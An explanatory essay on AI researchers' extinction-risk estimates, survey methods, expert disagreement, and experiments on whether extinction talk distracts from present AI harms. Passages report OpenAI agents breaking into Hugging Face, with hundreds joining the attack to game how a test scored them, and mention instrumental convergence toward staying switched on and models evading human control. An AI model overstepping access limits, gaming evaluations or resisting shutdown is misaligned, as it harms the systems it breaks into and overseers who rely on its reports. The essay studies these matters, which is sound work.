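AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

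AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the wording of the extinction questions. Each respondent answered one of three versions, assigned at random:

- The general version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The control version asked about the same outcome, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.
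- The deadline version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

The table compares the two latest rounds. The 2023 mean comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reused the general question with an audience at Harvard.

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
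| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| General extinction question, median answer | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question, mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher, with some as high as 100%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which leaves readers with no consensus to trust. His conclusion is fair about the number, but most of these researchers agree that the chance is too high to ignore, and many people would refuse to board a plane with even a 1% chance of crashing.

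The median doubled, which makes the change since 2023 look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean rose by about two points and is a better guide to how much opinion moved.

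In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, the researchers disagreed about how quickly AI should develop. According to Portfolio, 34% would be most optimistic about the future if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed faster. Many more, 72%, supported more safety research.

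### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, the 'loss of control' version of the extinction question had a median of 10%, while the general version had a median of 5%. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

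Experts' answers about timing are even more inconsistent. In 2024, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also describes a pattern of forecasters placing human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks them. The evidence for this pattern is limited, but the 2024 median, 18 years away, fits it well. Experts this unsure about when powerful AI will arrive can't know the chance of extinction to within a few percentage points.

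The format in which people have to express a probability may affect their estimates of extinction risk the most. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which researchers told one group about unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would enter 0% or 1% in a survey, not 5%. It also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't, so thinking about it doesn't seem to lower estimates sharply.

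The answers also depend on what respondents imagined. The questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as death, and AI Impacts says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total, so "AI experts see a 10% chance of extinction" is a poor summary. Respondents may have made different assumptions about politics too. A researcher who answers 2% because she expects governments to step in may still think AI would be dangerous without them.

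In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics objected to how AI Impacts framed the question in the 2023 round of its survey. AI Impacts answers that half the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

### What a low response rate can do

About 760 researchers gave an answer of at least 10% in 2024, just under 4% of everyone AI Impacts emailed. Nobody can tell from the replies alone whether the people who didn't respond have similar views or ignored the email because they find the subject silly.

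AI Impacts took several steps to keep worried researchers from being overrepresented in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and participants were paid. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit over the mention of extinction. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the full sample, which is the best evidence that worried researchers didn't skew the result.

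These checks are fairly persuasive for 2023. But the response rate then fell by a third, and only a very narrow majority of 2024 respondents gave an estimate of 10% or more, so a slight excess of worried people among them could have raised the median from 5% to 10%. There is a small sign of such a bias. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they hadn't taken part, two of the 12 who gave a reason said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. Other biases run the opposite way. In 2023, for example, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates when they did.

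### Whether academics and company staff agree

Alexander relied on this survey for his claim that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The respondents, whom he describes as mostly academics with no company affiliation, are clearly concerned, but the survey is badly suited to comparing their level of concern with that of company staff.

AI Impacts compared industry and academia in 2023 and found a median of at least 5% in both groups. But "industry" includes anyone who works for a business, such as an engineer who plans delivery routes for a supermarket. Frontier developers' employees are probably under-represented in the 2024 round because, as Portfolio explains, their companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The survey therefore can't directly show whether people with a financial stake are more worried than people without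 one.

The numbers that insiders give in public are mostly higher than the survey median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure comes from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams are over-represented.

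### Other surveys from 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland conducted in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts thought that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

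This study set a much lower bar for harm than AI Impacts did, which makes its result sound far more alarming. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. The categories also overlap, so the researchers warned against adding the 18 probabilities together. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five. These experts specialise in assessing AI's risks, so they may be more worried than the average AI researcher, and the method encourages them to influence one another.

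These experts chose misuse and the abuse of power more often than AI's own dangerous capabilities when naming their top three concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. The last category includes AI systems with more autonomy or the ability to improve themselves.

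The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which seems to describe the same survey, reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

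That is more than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The events of 2026 may well have changed some minds, but the two surveys also asked different questions of different people. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, and a survey about AI taken during that autumn's argument may have attracted people with the strongest views.

### How experts differ from the public

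Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

This is consistent with the experts' median estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, because someone can think AI will probably help and still see a serious risk of catastrophe. It also suggests that people who build careers in AI tend to like it, which makes their concern somewhat harder to dismiss as hostility to technology.

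Researchers may be no more pessimistic than voters about extinction. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. Someone who gives an event a one-in-four chance wouldn't normally call it likely, so if the researchers had been asked The Argument's question, fewer than 27% would probably have said yes.

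The public also expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares predictions of when AI will manage 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2028. Ordinary people therefore seem to expect AI to do them more harm even though they expect it to improve more slowly, perhaps because they think first of their jobs.

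Like the public, experts rarely treat extinction as their main worry. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in response to an open-ended question. Even among AI Impacts' respondents, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

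### What separates the worried from the unworried

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that they fell into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The first camp would expect better AI to do more of what its owner wants, while the second would expect a more capable AI with the wrong goal to be harder to stop.

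Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about the ideas behind the concern. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Many sceptics may therefore never have considered one of the main arguments for concern.

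But familiarity and worry may be linked because worried people seek out arguments about AI risk, while people who think the arguments are nonsense may not bother to learn them. Other evidence for the link is weak. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only slightly higher estimates of the risk. Before the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave no higher estimates than people who had heard little, though everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone.

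### Hinton, Bengio and the academic sceptics

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the technique behind today's AI. They now disagree about how dangerous AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%.

In September 2026, the BBC asked Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls it "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", because people have never before created beings that might become smarter than themselves. He thinks such a system could do enormous damage just by talking to people, or design deadly viruses. Bengio is most worried about systems that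 act on their own instead of only answering questions. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

Alexander presents both men as experts not backed by a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023, so he is better described as a former insider who quit to speak freely. LeCun has the largest known commercial stake of the three and is by far the least worried. That counts against the idea that money makes experts exaggerate, though three people are too few to establish a pattern.

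Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start an AI safety non-profit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, does not share the alarm of some other former employees. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she objects that a scientific claim has to be one that people could prove or disprove. Her criticism applies well to confident predictions like Williams's 70%. It would be less fair to someone who says only that the risk is unknown and might be high, since "AI will certainly remain under control" is equally hard to test.

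Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily make a virus that kills everyone. He told Scripps News that if biology were that predictable, designing drugs would be very easy. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, suggested that a clever enough AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, but that person would still face all the practical difficulties Xing describes. Xing's objection is about extinction more than loss of control, which can happen without a laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

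Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity. They expect businesses and governments to take decades to adopt it fully, because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly, and they think this will give people time to build in safeguards. They also consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. Their case depends on companies adopting AI cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. But David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war.

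### How independent outside experts are

An academic can have a financial interest in AI without working for a frontier developer. Companies fund university research and offer salaries that few universities could match. In an advert in Hanania's essay, the AI company Mechanize offered software engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000. A doctoral student who hopes for a job like that might be reluctant to annoy the industry.

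It is harder to say which way this would bias the student's views. Someone who wants to join Anthropic's safety team has a reason to sound worried, while someone who wants to work for LeCun has a reason to sound calm. Career choice may matter more than money. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it, which would make AI researchers as a group too relaxed about the risk. But people who think AI will never achieve much may also choose other careers, and they would have given very low estimates of the risk.

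According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Palisade interviewed, encouraged viewers to be wary of what she said because an AI company pays her.

Outside experts also depend on companies for much of their evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate what its agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test was scoring them and game the scoring. A professor who became more worried after reading their findings reached her own conclusion, but she relied on evidence that OpenAI had chosen to make available.

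This objection is weaker for older concerns. AI Impacts' respondents gave their answers in December 2024, long before the break-ins, and Hinton was already warning about AI in 2023. The basic arguments also don't require company secrets. Anyone can follow the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and university researchers can train a small agent and watch it learn the wrong goal.

Agreement can also be weaker evidence when people draw on the same ideas. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models learned from much of the same text, so they shouldn't be counted as 241 more experts. Human researchers are far more independent, but they read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so the 760 who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe didn't each reach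 that view separately.

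## How people form their views, and whether extinction talk distracts

Reading that AI could end humanity makes people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but doesn't seem to make them less worried about the harms AI already causes. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people read a few headlines and answered questions right afterwards. Those experiments did not test the effect of months of news, or how legislators and charities use their limited time and money.

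Polls can't show whether alarming videos about AI frighten people or whether people who are already frightened seek them out. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning what people see, but few researchers have run them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments. Hardly any examined attitudes to human-level AI, the subject of many extinction warnings.

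### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't change them to suit the results.

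Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about present dangers, such as biased software and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

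Participants then rated outcomes that AI might cause. In February, a single question covered both how capable AI was of causing each outcome and how likely it was to do so, which made the answers hard to interpret. In May, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

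The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would normally pass even if all of them were false.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
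|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
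| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a modest change, but they had read only five headlines. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In February, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because the frightening news made the technology look worse overall. The June experiment found a smaller rise that could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that extinction talk increases concern about present harms is weak.

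One result from May fits the distraction hypothesis, but it didn't recur in June. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one from each category. Calculating back from the June p-value suggests that the true change was probably between −0.18 and +0.40, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

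In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They also thought the two would have roughly equal impact if they happened, which is strange because a catastrophe could mean human extinction. Some participants may have found extinction too far-fetched to rate as if it had really happened.

The paper's title says flatly that extinction narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

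### What five headlines can't test

The control group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read nothing, but a newspaper that doesn't run a story about extinction will usually run another story in its place. If an editor has room for one AI story and picks the one about extinction, readers may never hear about a welfare office whose software wrongly cut off people's benefits. Their concern about present harms wouldn't fall, but they would miss a reason for it to rise. Critics also worry about this effect, which the study didn't test because it measured how people react to what they read.

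The experiments also measured only how people reacted after a single sitting. By April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing a "flood of accessible content about the potential for AI disaster". Someone who sees such content every day might slowly lose interest in biased software, or tire of the disaster content and stop watching it. All three experiments took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when loss of control was easier to dismiss as science fiction.

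Ordinary readers don't write laws or award grants, so their responses may not show how extinction talk affects institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the hypothesis that extinction talk distracts individuals. It says questions about institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention remain open.

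### Laws, grants and searches after 2023

Some indirect evidence about institutions comes from 2023, when extinction first became a mainstream subject. If talk of extinction had distracted from present harms, we would expect governments to have given those harms less attention that year and funders to have spent less on them.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The summit at Bletchley Park in November fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle problems like bias.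 That division of labour is sensible if those governments then address these problems.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The members responsible did not rule out catastrophe.

Funding for groups that work on present harms also did not fall. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on addressing AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, though, so they may have decided on some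 of this funding before the extinction debate became prominent.

Google searches give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from other AI concerns. An analysis of searches from January 2022 onwards tried to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose, also by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear change. The results would be wrong if another event affected several of these searches at once, which was quite likely in 2023.

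This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Funding for work on bias, for instance, might have grown even faster. The evidence does make it hard to believe that present harms disappeared from view in 2023, as the worst version of the distraction hypothesis predicts, but it can't show what happened after the break-ins of 2026.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who sees AI as a normal technology, used to argue that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also no longer believed that campaigners against extinction drew policymakers away from present harms. He wrote that since Biden's order, these campaigners and those focused on present harms had often benefited from each other, though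 they were generally unwilling to work together.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they have little room to explain each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

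- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms AI does today. If both premises are true, talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

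For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than extinction talk, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also point out that executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence, usually by playing down risks.

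They find little evidence that companies keep the conversation on the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. For politicians, they cite Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. That example is out of date, because California now has a law on catastrophic risk. But a state can legislate on both subjects, so the new law doesn't show that legislators neglected deepfakes.

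The second premise assumes that extinction and present harms compete for attention. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they always do, and add that regulating present harms may also reduce the danger of catastrophe. But they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator who wants to remove bias might spend the budget on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

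The paper's conclusion that the argument is "largely unsupported" is fair given the evidence critics have offered. It doesn't show that distraction never happens, and several of the paper's replies rest on one or two examples. A critic could also make the argument without most of its first premise. If a committee has ten hours for AI this year and spends eight on superintelligence, only two are left for present harms, whatever happens to investment. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to count the hours in many committees, before and after warnings of extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk and so has a stake in the answer. The paper sets out every step of its reasoning, though, so readers can check it.

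### Which messages make people want to act

A message can make people more worried without getting them to sign a petition. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI they found most compelling. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by contacting their local representative.

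They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Forcing people to choose is useful because many will say that every danger worries them.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The paper's summary overstates this result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". It ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

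The method ranks messages against one another, with no neutral message for comparison, so low-ranked messages might still persuade many people who see no others. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also sharply lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health because of a line about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real. The survey measured what people find compelling but not what they do, since it didn't ask anyone to sign or write anything. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

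Trippenbach and his co-authors want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to do this. But they take extinction risk seriously, and they write that warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act. That made their result unwelcome in one sense, which makes it a little more believable. To explain it, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast things can grow and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. The survey didn't test any of these explanations.

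Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning about jobs and children, partly because public demand for rules on those subjects could also produce rules against catastrophe. Under this proposal, people who fear extinction would talk about present harms, which is nearly the opposite of extinction talk distracting from those harms.

An experiment on storytelling suggests another reason why extinction is a hard subject for campaigners. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes work led by Tabi Ward, who wrote short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a particular person who suffers and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, became more concerned after reading either version, but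 the stories about one victim had a larger effect because readers found them more vivid. Campaigners can tell the story of one teenager harmed by a chatbot, but human extinction has no victim yet and would kill about eight billion people, so it is harder to present through one person's story.

### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a much longer and more direct attempt at persuasion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

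About 180 people came to the event, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. The change looks larger in the median answer, which moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% before Soares spoke to 96% after.

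Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. This would make sense if the experts had already heard the arguments, but ten people are too few to conclude much.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI would kill everyone, and their estimate beforehand was already about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. The survey also had them assume that governments and others would leave AI companies largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker after listening for an hour. The study had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares had both been on stage at the event they studied. The results show that an hour of argument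 can move an interested audience by a few points, at least immediately afterward.

### Whether human-like language frightens people

Some critics argue that when journalists write that a model "thinks" or "decides", readers will imagine a mind that might turn against them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed answers from 815 people after excluding those who failed a reading test.

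Most participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbots' underlying models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of them read versions that described the systems in human-like terms. One of these versions said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

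The wording made little difference. Hou and her co-authors used Bayes factors to compare whether the results fit better with the wording having an effect or having none. When they combined the results for the two kinds of AI, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI could match human teachers. The participants read for less than an hour, so years of reading about AI that "wants" things could still have an effect.

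A separate group of 97 people became more negative about AI's effect on society after reading articles about severe dangers from AI. The results fitted a real change about 147,000 times better than no change. The group also had less faith in safety testing, and those results fitted a real change about 37 times better than no change. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

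Part of the problem may be that Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves, and gave everyone the questions in the same order. If the later questions were easier or harder to agree with, that could hide a change in opinion or make it look as if there was one. The finding on safety testing has the same weakness. The weakness matters much less in the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

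Together, the experiments suggest that readers respond more to the danger a text describes than to whether it describes AI as a person. They also suggest that it is easier to make people pessimistic about AI in general than to make them fear losing control of it.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

Arguments about motives would matter more to public opinion if people reacted differently to the same warning depending on who gave it. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same paragraph, which says that AI may escape human control within a decade, and telling a third of them that Dario Amodei wrote it, a third that Geoffrey Hinton did and a third that Jacob Coxon did. No published experiment on loss of control appears to have compared an executive, an academic and a former employee in this way.

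Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), included a similar experiment. Field randomly assigned each expert to read one of four passages, written by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a Wired journalist who didn't mention extinction. Field wanted to compare their arguments, but the passages also had different writers, so if experts found Russell more convincing than Aschenbrenner, nobody could tell whether his argument or his reputation was responsible. Each passage also had fewer than 30 readers, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

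In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. That result may not apply to AI company executives, who have a product to sell. Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, so they might discount an executive's warning, or they might take it more seriously because it seems to go against the company's interests. There isn't yet good evidence that the companies' warnings have frightened the public more than a professor's would.

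### Using AI

Surveys cover other influences on opinion, but there is less experimental evidence about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 adults surveyed online between 5 July and 1 August 2026 had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024.

People's confidence has grown faster than their knowledge. The share who say they understand the basics of how AI works rose from 50% to 59%. But when researchers asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, people got 48% right on average. Random guessing would be expected to get 50% right, although "don't know" answers may have lowered the average. Daily users were much more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but they scored 49%.

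People don't seem to learn much about AI by using it, and using it doesn't obviously reassure them. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. The share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% as use spread.

These figures can't separate the effect of using AI from the reasons people use it. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required it, so a worried accountant may use a chatbot every day because her manager insists. An enthusiast who never worried about AI would also count as a daily user. Their answers would partly cancel out in the average, even if using AI had made both more relaxed or both more afraid.

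### Party leaders

Many people follow politicians they trust on unfamiliar subjects. The Rutgers researchers found a change that fits this pattern. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of people with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed.

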